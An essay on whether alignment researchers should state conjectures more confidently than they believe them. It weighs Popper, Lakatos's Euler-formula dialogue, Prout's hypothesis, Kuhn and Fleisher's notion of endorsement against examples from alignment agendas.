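# Deliberate overclaiming in alignment research: when strong conjectures help and when they entrench error

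## What deliberate overclaiming is, and why alignment research invites it

Deliberate overclaiming means stating a claim more confidently than one believes it, because one expects the stronger statement to advance inquiry. For example, a researcher might announce that two quantities are enough to predict some behaviour of an AI system, while privately thinking that a third probably matters too, in the hope of provoking a colleague into finding it. Researchers have the most scope to do this in fields that have not settled their basic concepts. AI alignment is usually considered one of these fields, though not by everyone.

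### A field without agreed concepts

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines AI alignment as the technical problem of keeping the objectives and behaviour of highly capable AI systems acceptably compatible with human values, even in the worst case and under adversarial pressure. Researchers working on the problem often call their field "preparadigmatic", a term that goes back to the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement striking enough to draw a lasting group of researchers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. Optics had no paradigm before Newton. One group thought light was particles given off by bodies, another thought it was a change in the medium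 between the body and the eye, and each writer "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that schools in this position disagree about procedures, theories and even metaphysics, and that they spend much of the effort that could have gone into a research tradition arguing with one another.

Some alignment researchers reject the label. Kuhn drew his cases largely from sciences that aim at discovery, where rival schools could disagree about what counts as an explanation. Alignment instead aims to build an advanced AI system that is good for humanity. These researchers argue that the field agrees well enough on that goal and is confused only about how to reach it, so Kuhn's picture of warring schools fits it badly.

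The disagreement is broader than the objection implies. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish three ideals that are all called alignment: an AI system that reliably does the tasks people give it, one that does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and one that does not pursue undesirable ends of its own and escape human control. These ideals can conflict. Work that stops language models from making things up serves the first and often the second, but a researcher who fears a takeover may oppose it because it makes a possibly hostile system more competent. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that alignment is not even well defined, since it presumes a stable and identifiable set of human values. So the label seems fair for the field as a whole, though the objection is stronger when applied only to researchers who share a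 worry about takeover.

Kuhn's account also suggests why people in a field without a paradigm are tempted to overclaim. In such a field, he observed, every fact that might bear on the subject looks equally relevant, and researchers gather facts almost at random. With a strong belief, they at least know where to look. Kuhn quoted Francis Bacon: "Truth emerges more readily from error than from confusion." Some eighteenth-century electricians, for example, believed that electricity was a fluid. This explained the known attractions and repulsions poorly, but it led them to try bottling electricity, and the attempt produced the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Kuhn thought that casual exploration might never have led anyone to it.

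Kuhn's story doesn't quite support using that line to justify deliberate overclaiming. The electricians he describes believed the idea that led them, so their success is evidence that a poorly supported conviction can be useful, but it doesn't show whether a feigned one can be. Benjamin Franklin's theory became the paradigm largely because it explained the jar, which other electricians could see was worth explaining, and no school won the field by announcing that it had the answer.

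Another difficulty is that few alignment claims can be tested quickly. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that progress towards general intelligence currently favours operational rigour, while alignment depends more on conceptual and epistemic rigour. A good benchmark score will not settle whether a definition of "goal" is right. Navaie adds that researchers cannot ethically test a dangerous system until it fails, so their evidence stays sparse and indirect. In a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The survey was small, used a single coder and included no work from agent foundations, the part of alignment that seeks mathematical accounts of agency, goals, optimisation and abstraction. Still, if outside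 checking is anywhere near that rare, researchers have reason to provoke critics, but also to worry that none will respond.

### Content, stated confidence and credence

Discussions of bold claims tend to run together how much a claim says, how confident it sounds and how confident its author is. Call these its content, its stated confidence and the author's credence. Suppose a researcher suspects that whether an AI system seeks power depends only on its goal and on how far ahead it plans, and gives this idea one chance in five. The researcher could put it in writing in any of these ways:

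- As a hedged remark: "Goals and planning horizons may have something to do with power-seeking."
- As a labelled conjecture: "Conjecture: a system's goal and planning horizon settle whether it seeks power. I put this at about 20 per cent. Two systems that match on both, only one of which seeks power, would refute it."
- As a flat assertion: "A system's goal and planning horizon settle whether it seeks power."

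The hedged remark has so little content that hardly anything could refute it. The labelled conjecture and the flat assertion make the same claim, so the same pair of systems would refute either one. They differ only in stated confidence. Only the flat assertion is an overclaim, and only because its author is less confident than the wording implies. A colleague who was 95 per cent confident in the idea could publish the same sentence and hardly overclaim. Readers therefore cannot recognise a deliberate overclaim from its wording alone. They also need evidence of how confident the author was at the time, which authors seldom leave.

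There is a simple piece of probability behind the temptation. Let W be the weak claim that goal and horizon have some bearing on power-seeking, and S the strong claim that they settle it. Whenever S is true W is true as well, so

P(S) ≤ P(W).

Adding content to a claim can never make it more probable. If a researcher gives the weaker claim W a probability of 0.95 and the stronger claim S a probability of 0.20, then stating S in the tone that suited W overstates the case by 0.75. People often do this by accident when they sharpen a sentence, but a deliberate overclaimer does it knowingly.

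A conjecture can also become more specific without anyone claiming it is true. In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, describes filling in more and more detail about an imagined training algorithm, because the detail can reveal that the abstract story was incoherent. The added detail makes the story easier to refute, and Christiano doesn't have to sound sure of it.

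### Sufficiency claims and definition claims

Strong claims in alignment theory often take one of two forms. One is the sufficiency claim, that a named set of quantities or conditions is all that is needed. For example, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives conditions that guarantee that one agent can express its internal variables in terms of another's, provided the two make the same predictions about their environment. This is a mathematical result, so it can be stated without hedging, but it would be overclaiming to announce on thin evidence that real AI systems meet the conditions. Outside alignment theory, *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* mentions a hedged sufficiency claim, the prominent view that scaling up computing power "may be largely sufficient" for progress in AI.

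A definition claim is a claim that a formal definition correctly captures an informal concept. An example is the proposal of the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which Jha and colleagues quote, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", an idea Legg and Hutter also wrote as a formula. (Some alignment theorists speak of a "True Name" when a definition captures its concept completely.)

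To refute a sufficiency claim, a critic needs two cases that match on every named quantity but have different outcomes. Refuting a definition claim takes a case where the formula disagrees with the concept, such as a system that scores high on the formula but that nobody would call intelligent. The defender can always reply that the ordinary concept was muddled and the formula improves on it. That reply is sometimes right, but it makes an overclaimed definition harder to dislodge than an overclaimed list of sufficient quantities.

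### Claims as scaffolding

The usual excuse for overclaiming is that the claim was only scaffolding. A claim is scaffolding if its author expects to replace it and people organise work around it in the meantime. The first condition distinguishes scaffolding from a theory, which its author means to keep, and the second distinguishes it from a guess that nobody builds on.

Alignment researcher Adam Shimi describes this process sympathetically in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). Shimi argues that research passes through many insufficient ideas, which people correct, refine and mostly throw away, keeping a small piece. One example is Eliciting Latent Knowledge, the Alignment Research Center's problem of how to get an AI system to report what it knows. Shimi disagreed with the constraints, the Center's statement of the problem and every proposed solution, but still valued the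 work because it pushed people either to solve the problem or to explain why it was impossible or irrelevant.

However, Shimi opens his post by admitting that he would not bet on any current alignment proposal. He wants more imperfect ideas, but he does not ask anyone to sound surer of them. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, describes a hypothesis about when a model is very likely to turn out aligned. It says it is "not certain of this hypothesis", but reports that the hypothesis has already motivated major parts of its safety research. Researchers can evidently organise a good deal of work around a claim they admit they are unsure of, so anyone who defends overclaiming as scaffolding has to show what the extra confidence adds.

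### Fraud, honest error and hype

Someone who deliberately overclaims says more than they believe, which raises the question of whether overclaiming is research misconduct. The Office of Research Integrity's *Honest Error* (2025) gives the US federal definition of misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, excluding honest error and differences of opinion. The rule governs health research funded by the US Public Health Service, so it is only a point of comparison for alignment research. The office defines fabrication as making up data or results, so an overclaimed conjecture doesn't qualify, because a bare conjecture reports neither. Falsification includes omitting results so that the record misrepresents the research. A researcher who asserted a conjecture while withholding a known counterexample would come close to falsification, and might be committing it.

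Deliberate overclaiming also differs from honest error, in which someone says what they believe but is wrong. A deliberate overclaimer says more than they believe, and may turn out to be right. Our imagined researcher, for example, had a one in five chance of being right.

Hype is the hardest concept to separate from deliberate overclaiming. Intemann (2022), in *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, treats it as exaggeration of the positive side of science that undermines the goals of communication in a given setting, which include accuracy, trust and enthusiasm. Hype can be unintentional, and every sentence in it can be true. Intemann's example is the coverage of a stem cell trial in eighteen stroke patients. The trial tested safety and could not show that the treatment worked, but the coverage focused on a patient who was walking again. Deliberate overclaiming is intentional and aims to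 draw criticism from colleagues, whereas hype typically sacrifices other goals to enthusiasm. But Intemann's test depends on how the audience will use the claim. An overclaim that colleagues take as a challenge can reach a funder who takes it as a finding, and for that funder it may work exactly as hype does, whatever its author intended.

### What would count as help, and as harm

An overclaim helps if it brings a counterexample sooner, or if the attempt to refute it leaves the field with better concepts. Both benefits should be measured against stating the same idea modestly and labelling it a conjecture. The overclaim also has to concern the problem researchers are trying to solve. A reader of Shimi's post pointed out that the history of science is full of poor-looking ideas that ended up solving some problem or other, whereas alignment researchers need to solve a particular one.

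The chief harm of deliberate overclaiming is entrenchment, in which a claim keeps guiding work after the reasons against it have become good enough to justify changing what people work on. A claim can have known problems without being entrenched. Kuhn held that no paradigm ever explains all the facts it is confronted with. Franklin's theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, yet electricians who kept it did better work than their predecessors. Contemporaries will often disagree about when the reasons against a claim have become good enough.

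Outsiders can also be misled. Abram Demski, who works on agent foundations, gives an example in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*. Alignment writers often raise the possibility that an AI system trained on rewards will "wirehead", or seize control of its own reward signal. They do so to show how someone's plan could fail, since the reward signal cannot rule such a system out. Demski thinks a newcomer could understandably conclude that researchers are confident it will happen, and might then build a plan on that assumption. Nobody in this example overclaimed, but if readers mistake even an honest objection for a prediction, they are unlikely to discount a flat assertion correctly.

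Four views bear on whether deliberate overclaiming does enough good to justify the harm. The first is that strong claims expose errors faster. This is in the spirit of the philosopher Karl Popper, who pictured scientists as forever trying to refute their most important theories. The second is that researchers should commit to a claim and defend it through its early troubles. Kuhn thought normal science requires such commitment, and Imre Lakatos allowed for it in his account of research programmes. The third is that claims should be no stronger than their evidence supports. Navaie takes this view, and wants the evidence for a safety claim to be more stringent when the possible failures are more severe and harder to reverse. The fourth is that bold conjectures are welcome as long as their authors label them as conjectures, state the uncertainty, and preferably say what would refute them.

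## The view that strong claims find errors faster

The first of the four views holds that a researcher should claim more than anyone yet knows, at least early in an inquiry, so that someone else can show where the claim fails. On this view, people are mistaken to soften their claims to avoid being wrong, as they usually do, because a vague claim can survive for years without teaching anyone anything. Popper gave the logical argument for the view, Lakatos gave a detailed mathematical example, and Adam Shimi has argued for something close to it in alignment.

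### Content and probability

Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, held that a refutation is a step forward, because people learn from it what is difficult about the problem they are trying to solve. It follows that they should want conjectures with a lot of content, since those can fail in more ways. Popper used a weather forecast to show that adding content can make a claim less probable. Let A be "it will rain on Friday" and B be "it will be fine on Saturday". Someone who asserts both says more than someone who asserts only A, but is no more likely to be right, because P(A and B) ≤ P(A), as in the power-seeking example. A and B can each be true or false, which gives four possible outcomes. Two of these would refute A, and three would refute the joint forecast. If A and B are independent, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the joint forecast has a probability of 0.3, so the forecaster's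 chance of being wrong rises from 40 to 70 per cent.

The inequality makes overclaiming risky, but Popper used it to argue that scientists do not aim for high probability. If they did, they would do best by saying almost nothing. A scientist, he wrote, "does not care for highly probable trivialities" but for bold hypotheses open to severe tests. He was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who had treated a high degree of confirmation, understood as a kind of probability, as a goal for science.

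Making a claim less probable helps only if the added content bears on the problem and somebody can test it. A forecaster who added the winner of Saturday's horse race to a weather forecast would be claiming more, but wouldn't learn any more about the weather. Popper also believed that passing tests never makes a theory probable. Many philosophers reject that, but the case for strong claims doesn't depend on it.

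### How quickly tests catch a false universal claim

Suppose a researcher claims that every AI system trained in a certain way will accept correction from its operators, when in fact 5 per cent of such systems will not. If colleagues test systems drawn independently at random, each test has a 0.95 chance of missing the problem. The chance that n tests turn up at least one counterexample is

1 − 0.95ⁿ.

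One counterexample is enough to refute the claim, and the chance of finding at least one in 59 tests is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.951, or about 95 per cent.

A more cautious colleague says instead that systems trained this way usually accept correction. This claim is true, and the roughly three failures that the same 59 tests would turn up on average would not refute it. But the colleague can ignore those failures, because "usually" already allows for them. Someone who holds the universal claim has to explain them or give it up, and the field may need that explanation.

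This arithmetic depends on random testing, however, and researchers tend to test cases they already know. If only one in a thousand of those familiar cases is a failure, it takes nearly 3,000 tests to reach the same 95 per cent chance of finding one. Even with random testing, the claim that fails 5 per cent of the time has about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten tests. So in a field like alignment, where tests are few, critics can expose a strong claim's errors quickly only if they know where it is likely to fail.

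### Euler's formula

Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, shows how they can find out. The work is a dialogue between a teacher and an advanced class, with the real history in the footnotes. They discuss Leonhard Euler's 1750 conjecture about polyhedra, which are roughly solids with flat faces and straight edges. Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces.

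The Teacher offers a proof that the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy had published in 1811:

1. Imagine that the polyhedron is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Since one face has gone, V − E + F should now be 1.
2. Draw diagonals across the faces until they are all triangles. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total does not change.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face, so again the total stays the same. The last triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, as required.

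The pupils doubt all three steps. The Teacher admits to not being sure of them either, but points out that the class now has at least three claims to attack instead of one. For Lakatos this is much of the value of a proof. Even a failed proof breaks the conjecture into smaller claims, and a critic can look for a case that violates one of them. For example, the pupil Alpha finds the picture frame below by looking for a solid that will not stretch flat after losing a face.

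| Solid | V − E + F |
|---|---|
| Cube | 8 − 12 + 6 = 2 |
| Nested cubes (a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside) | 16 − 24 + 12 = 4 |
| Picture frame, with edges running across its corner joints | 16 − 32 + 16 = 0 |
| Crested cube (a small cube standing on a larger one) | 16 − 24 + 11 = 3 |

The Swiss mathematician Simon Lhuilier published all three counterexamples in 1812–13, about sixty years after Euler's conjecture. They took so long partly because people had mostly checked convex solids such as cubes, prisms and pyramids, which have no dents or holes. The formula holds for all convex solids, so more tests on them could not have refuted it.

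### What to do with a counterexample

One pupil wants to abandon the conjecture. Another, Delta, replies that the nested cubes are a monster, not a polyhedron. Delta redefines "polyhedron" to exclude them, and redefines it again each time the class produces another counterexample. Lakatos calls this monster-barring. Alpha asks sarcastically why Delta doesn't define a polyhedron as anything that obeys the formula, which would settle the dispute forever and leave nothing to investigate.

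Beta prefers exception-barring, which means accepting the counterexamples and restricting the claim. Beta first says the formula holds for all polyhedra without cavities or tunnels. But nobody can know that such a list of exceptions is complete. Lhuilier seems to have thought his was, but he had missed a pair of tetrahedra joined along a single edge, which gives 3 instead of 2. Beta then restricts the claim to convex polyhedra, where the formula holds, but this excludes too much. If you replace one face of a cube with a shallow pyramid pointing inwards, the solid is no longer convex, yet 9 − 16 + 9 is still 2.

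The Teacher instead goes back to the proof and asks which step the counterexample breaks. Nested cubes and the picture frame break the first step, because neither will stretch flat after losing a face. The Teacher therefore makes that step a condition and calls a polyhedron that meets it "simple". The crested cube is simple, but it breaks the second step. Its small cube stands in the middle of the larger cube's top face, leaving a ring-shaped face around it, and a single cut across a ring does not divide it in two. The Teacher therefore adds a second condition, that every face must be "simply connected", meaning that any diagonal cuts it into two pieces. The improved theorem is that V − E + F = 2 for every simple polyhedron whose faces are all simply connected. Lakatos calls this method lemma-incorporation, where a lemma is a smaller claim that a proof relies on.

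Of these responses, only lemma-incorporation clearly improves the concept. Exception-barring can produce a true theorem, but convexity has little to do with why the formula works. The Teacher's two conditions come from the reasoning, so they explain why the formula fails for the exceptions. They also extend the formula to things nobody had called polyhedra, such as a globe with countries drawn on it, provided no country forms a ring around another. Later in the dialogue, the class generalizes the formula so that it gives the right value for the picture frame, which had been a counterexample. For a solid with h separate tunnels and no cavities or ring-shaped faces, the formula becomes V − E + F = 2 − 2h, which gives 0 for the picture frame and −2 for a frame with two openings.

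Even then, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Removing the edges across the frame's corner joints turns its front and back each into a single ring-shaped face, and the count becomes 16 − 24 + 10 = 2. The frame now violates both conditions but still satisfies the original formula.

Monster-barring can be honest, and Lakatos has a pupil called Pi defend it. Pi argues that early geometers never meant "polyhedron" to cover picture frames, so the critics stretched the concept while Delta kept it as it was. *A Formal Approach to Lakatosian Heuristics* (Baskent, 2012) similarly describes monsters as objects that nobody had in mind when the conjecture was put forward. An alignment theorist who says "that system isn't really an agent" may likewise be reporting honestly what they meant by the word. But even if their reply is fair, nobody may learn anything more about agents from it.

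The example supports the view that strong claims help, with two qualifications. First, lemma-incorporation requires an argument. If a researcher announces that two quantities are sufficient and gives no reasons, a critic who finds a counterexample cannot trace it to a faulty step, and can only reject the claim, add an exception or dispute what its terms mean. An overclaim is therefore much more useful when it comes with a detailed argument, even a shaky one.

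Second, mathematicians can reach the improved theorem cautiously, by proving the formula for convex polyhedra, noticing that the proof never used convexity, and then gradually widening the theorem. The Teacher finds nothing wrong with this. Beta eventually concludes that whether to approach the truth through false overstatements or true understatements is a matter of temperament. I think this undersells overstatement somewhat, since someone who starts from a safe theorem doesn't have to consider counterexamples like the picture frame. Still, a strong opening claim is only one way to improve a concept.

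### Productive mistakes in alignment

Shimi's *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* makes a looser argument of the same kind. Its title comes from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who recalled that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Shimura tried to imitate him and found good mistakes hard to make. Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's Last Theorem by way of the conjecture the two men had formulated. Shimi adds that Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's. He also borrows a habit from the investor Paul Graham, who looks at a lame-sounding startup and asks what it might grow into.

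Shimi then goes through seven alignment agendas, doubting each and finding something to value in each. He had different kinds of doubt. Sometimes he was unsure that a claim about the world was true:

- John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is, roughly, that different minds will settle on many of the same high-level concepts. Shimi was unsure that it was correct, but thought it had changed how people discuss the fragility of human values.
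- Steven Byrnes works on aligning AI built along the lines of the human brain. Shimi was not convinced that such AI would arrive before systems based on ordinary machine learning, but he credited Byrnes with a robust way of bringing results from neuroscience into alignment.
- Andrew Critch studies risks that arise from the interaction of many systems and institutions. Shimi did not know whether competitive pressure was strong enough to cause the problems Critch described, but thought the field had neglected this kind of structural thinking.

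In other cases Shimi wondered whether the work addressed the right problem. Alex Turner had proved theorems about when optimal behaviour tends to involve gaining power. Shimi asked whether the theorems left out how an agent spends power, and whether the range of goals they covered matched the way real systems acquire goals, though he did not dispute the mathematics. He worried that Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of learning in a world too complex for the learner to model exactly, did not address the crucial task of inferring human values. He was also unsure whether Evan Hubinger's "training stories", a format for explaining why a training process should produce the desired model, were the right way to argue that a system is aligned.

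Popper's argument fits the first group best, since evidence could show that those claims are false. It fits the second group less well, because a theorem can be true and a framework coherent while both miss the problem, and no counterexample would reveal this. Shimi praises these agendas mostly for clearer concepts and better discussion, and he does not report that anyone learned something by refuting one. His praise for Eliciting Latent Knowledge comes closest to such a report.

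One reader who objected in the comments agreed that many great ideas had looked like garbage at first, but bet that a lot of garbage had looked like garbage too. Shimi chose his examples from the successes, so they don't show how often an unpromising idea turns out to be important. Suppose that ten out of 1,000 unpromising ideas turn out to be important, and that only two important ideas looked promising from the start. Then 10 of the 12 important ideas looked unpromising at first, even though 99 per cent of unpromising ideas never became important. The reader also asked whether the unpromising ideas that later succeeded had any recognisable qualities at the time. Lakatos's example suggests one, an argument detailed enough for critics to repair, but a single example is weak evidence.

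Shimi also wanted researchers to pursue many different approaches, since no one person is good at finding every kind of evidence. A reader replied that variety is healthy when it results from many people thinking carefully about the problem, but that people who aim for it directly may abandon careful thinking too early. The same danger applies to strong claims, because a researcher who values boldness for its own sake can easily produce bold claims that aren't worth refuting.

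The most serious objection is that alignment researchers have a particular problem to solve. Lakatos's Teacher can be relaxed about missing the target, and remarks that Columbus found something interesting although he never reached India. It is fine for a mathematician to set out to explain solids and end up with a theory of surfaces. But if alignment researchers set out to make a dangerous system safe and end up with a good theory of something else, the system is still dangerous. Strong claims can be useful in alignment too, but they are likely to help less than their record in other fields suggests.

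One reader asked whether alignment might be unsolvable, as some problems in mathematics and computing have proved to be. The reader wanted at least a few people to try to prove it impossible, and later reported that Shimi was open to such arguments. This objection fits the case for strong claims, because "no method can solve this" is a very strong claim that a single working method would refute.

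### High content or false confidence

None of this yet shows that researchers should sound surer than they are. If adding content makes a claim less probable, as in Popper's inequality, researchers should generally be least confident in their boldest conjectures. Someone who takes Popper's advice to make bold claims and then asserts them flatly ignores what his reason for boldness implies about their probability. Sounding sure also doesn't make errors easier to find by testing, since 59 random tests are as likely to refute a claim labelled as a conjecture as the same claim asserted flatly.

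The Teacher in Lakatos's dialogue does not deliberately overclaim either. When Beta claims to have gone beyond guesswork to insight, the Teacher objects, preferring "conscious guessing" because it takes both courage and modesty. The confident people in the footnotes fare worse. In 1890, more than seventy-five years after Lhuilier's paper, the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières wrote that Cauchy's proof had put the formula beyond doubt, and he dismissed nested cubes and picture frames as not really polyhedra.

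A high-content claim can harden in this way even when its author is modest and candid. Lakatos points out that Newton's theory of gravitation began as a daring guess that Newton partly distrusted. Within a few decades, because nobody had refuted it, people took its axioms to be certain and dismissed its critics as eccentrics. False confidence presumably adds to the risk of entrenchment.

False confidence might attract more critics. If a labelled conjecture that fails in 5 per cent of cases draws 20 random tests, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one refutes it. If a flat assertion of the same conjecture draws 59 tests, the chance is 95 per cent. That would be an advantage, and Lakatos's footnotes contain what looks like an example. In 1826 the geometer Jakob Steiner concluded that all polyhedra obey Euler's formula, although he had read Lhuilier's list of exceptions. His conclusion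 provoked Johann Hessel to write a paper in 1832 that included the joined tetrahedra Lhuilier had missed.

But there is no sign that Steiner privately doubted the formula, and Lhuilier's paper already contained most of Hessel's other results. Hessel learned this just after submitting his own paper, and published anyway because recent authors were still ignoring the exceptions. If Steiner had called the formula a conjecture and repeated Lhuilier's list of exceptions, Hessel could have started from that list instead of rediscovering most of it.

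## The view that researchers should commit to a claim and defend it

Some philosophers hold that researchers should commit to a claim and defend it through its early troubles, because dropping every theory at its first failure would mean losing good theories along with bad ones. A young scientific theory usually faces awkward evidence from the start. Lakatos's Teacher can take every counterexample seriously because the class has a proof to repair, but a young theory rarely comes with one.

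*Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) gives a medical example. In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. Treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and an influential study from 1954 suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had some promising results for the theory that bacteria caused many ulcers, but the evidence as a whole was against them. They pursued the theory anyway and eventually won a Nobel Prize. The 1954 evidence was genuine but misleading, and somebody had to work on the bacterial theory to discover that.

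Fleisher borrows the philosopher Larry Laudan's distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Researchers have good reason to pursue a theory if it can be tested or suggests new experiments, but these features hardly make it more probable. Most testable theories are false, yet researchers learn something from a test whichever way it comes out. This justifies working on an improbable claim, but shielding the claim from criticism requires a further argument.

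### Lakatos's research programmes

Lakatos supplied one in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). He began from a point of logic. Scientists never derive a prediction P from a theory H alone. They also need auxiliary assumptions A, for example about their instruments. If P turns out false, all that follows is

not (H and A),

so the theory's supporters are free to blame A. Lakatos thought they were often right to do so, and that critics should judge a whole series of theories instead of a single one. He called such a series a research programme, and described it in four parts:

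- The hard core is the set of claims that supporters decide to treat as irrefutable.
- The protective belt consists of the auxiliary assumptions, which supporters adjust when a prediction fails.
- The negative heuristic is the rule against blaming the hard core for a failure.
- The positive heuristic is a plan, partly worked out in advance, for developing the belt.

These rules alone would let anyone defend any claim, so Lakatos added a test. Each change to the belt should predict something the previous version gave no reason to expect, and these predictions should occasionally come true. Lakatos called a programme progressive if it meets this standard and degenerating if its supporters only patch it after each failure.

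His example of a programme that began amid contrary evidence was William Prout's. In 1815 Prout, an English doctor and chemist, suggested that the atomic weight of every element is a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine, at about 35.5, clearly didn't fit. Prout's supporters could blame impure samples and crude methods, which gave chemists a reason to improve both. But better measurements did not support the hypothesis, and in 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas, who was sympathetic at first, concluded that it was an illusion.

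Some chemists tried to rescue it by shrinking the unit. Jean-Charles de Marignac proposed half the weight of hydrogen, which accommodated chlorine, and Jean-Baptiste Dumas later proposed a quarter. These changes protected the claim by making it harder to refute. No weight can be further than half a unit from a multiple of the unit, so the largest possible miss fell from 0.5 with a unit of one to 0.125 with a unit of a quarter. A chemist whose measurement error was as large as 0.125 could not have refuted Dumas's version.

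The change that worked came a century after Prout. In 1913 Frederick Soddy proposed that atoms of one element can differ in weight while behaving alike chemically. Roughly three-quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight of about 35 and the rest about 37, and

0.75 × 35 + 0.25 × 37 = 35.5.

Chemists had been weighing a mixture that no chemical method could purify. Soddy's idea also passed Lakatos's test, because it implied that lead from uranium ores should weigh less than ordinary lead, and chemists confirmed this in 1914.

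Prout's supporters were partly right, but the case for commitment is weaker than it looks. Soddy was studying radioactivity, not trying to save Prout's hypothesis, so a century of loyalty to it may have contributed little to the discovery. The hypothesis also survived only in altered form, since an atom of the lighter kind of chlorine weighs about 34.7 times as much as a hydrogen atom, which is still not a whole number.

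### Kuhn on dogma

Kuhn defended commitment on different grounds. In *The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research* (1963), he argued that research depends on the firm convictions scientists gain in training about what the world contains and which questions are worth asking, even though these convictions make them resist new ideas. People who take a framework for granted can spend years on details that would otherwise seem pointless. They also know exactly what to expect, so they notice when something goes wrong. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn used the discovery of X-rays as an example. Wilhelm Röntgen saw a screen glow during an experiment in 1895 and stopped to investigate because he knew it shouldn't glow.

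Kuhn's argument applies poorly to alignment. He was describing mature sciences, whose members share a framework because a past achievement gave them confidence in it. In a preparadigmatic field such as alignment, a researcher who adopts a dogma becomes resistant to criticism but lacks the precise expectations that make anomalies stand out. Kuhn's scientists also believe in their framework, so his argument doesn't support researchers who only act convinced.

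### Endorsement without belief

Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* comes much closer to defending deliberate overclaiming. Its main example is Ellie, an imaginary entomologist who studies the brightly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. Ellie agrees that this is more likely, but hardly anyone is working on a newer hypothesis, that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. She takes it up, defends it against objections and sometimes asserts that it is true. Outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

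Fleisher thinks Ellie is behaving like an excellent researcher, and calls her attitude endorsement. A researcher endorses a claim within a field only if she:

1. is disposed to assert it, or to express commitment to it in some other way;
2. takes herself to be obliged to defend it;
3. uses it as a premise in further reasoning;
4. shapes her research partly around it;
5. stays committed to it when evidence and objections count against it;
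6. regards it as a live option, meaning that she does not know it is false; and
7. aims, in endorsing it, to promote healthy inquiry.

It is irrational to believe something you think is probably false, but Fleisher holds that you can rationally endorse it. When Ellie flatly asserts the signalling hypothesis to keep it under consideration, she is deliberately overclaiming, which may or may not mislead her readers. But she could also meet the first condition by telling colleagues that she thinks someone should defend the hypothesis and that she intends to.

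Why would endorsing an improbable theory be rational? Fleisher's answer is that some reasons concern the health of inquiry and not the truth of the theory. Suppose theory A has an 80 per cent chance of being true and theory B has 20 per cent. If everyone pursues the more probable theory, nobody works on B, and the field has nothing to fall back on if A fails. Fleisher borrows a remedy from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who would reward researchers for the difference they make. If s(n) is the probability that a project succeeds with n people working on it, one more person contributes

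m(n) = s(n + 1) − s(n).

Suppose theory A has at most a 0.8 chance of success and theory B at most 0.2. Each project starts with no chance, and each person who joins closes half of the remaining gap to its maximum. Three people on A give it a 0.7 chance. A fourth would raise that to 0.75, a gain of 0.05, but the same person working alone on B would give it a chance of 0.1. The fourth researcher would therefore increase the chance of success twice as much by working on the less probable theory.

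Strevens relied on prestige to make researchers behave this way. Fleisher instead puts the benefit into what a researcher with purely epistemic motives should care about. She should choose the endorsement with the highest expected value,

EV(Aₐ) = Σ P(Sᵢ | Aₐ) × u(Aₐ and Sᵢ),

where Aₐ is the act of endorsing theory a, the Sᵢ are the ways the world might be, and u is the value of each result. This is the ordinary formula for expected value. The novelty lies in what u has to reward. Following the philosopher Patrick Maher, Fleisher requires u to favour endorsing a theory when it is true over endorsing the same theory when it is false, to favour informative theories, and to penalise contradictions. He then adds a requirement that u rise with the researcher's marginal contribution, and another, which he calls Inertia, that the value of endorsing a theory go up significantly once she has endorsed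 it.

An obvious objection is that almost anything could count as a benefit to inquiry. If endorsing a theory lets a researcher work near a good sandwich shop, and she thinks better when well fed, she seems to have an epistemic reason to endorse it. Fleisher replies that each field has internal standards for which reasons count. A chess player who intimidates an opponent with a tattoo may win, but intimidation is not a chess reason for a move. This reply rules out the sandwich shop as a reason, but it is less helpful in alignment, where researchers still disagree about what the internal standards are.

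Fleisher also cites evidence that committed disagreement is useful. When researchers argued over whether small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores belonged to a new human species or to modern humans with a disorder, each side looked for new evidence and re-examined old assumptions. Experiments on group reasoning find that people argue better when they expect a challenge. But these benefits come from having opponents, so a field whose members all endorse the same bold claim does not get them.

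### Knowing when to stop

Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher and friend of Lakatos, raised the main objection to research programmes in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970). A degenerating programme can always recover, as Prout's did, so if its supporters may wait for a recovery, they can always argue for waiting a little longer. Unless there is a time limit, calling a programme "degenerating" never requires anyone to abandon it. But a time limit will sometimes make researchers abandon a programme just before it recovers, which is the mistake Lakatos wanted to avoid. Prout's supporters would have had to give up before Soddy's work under any limit shorter than a century.

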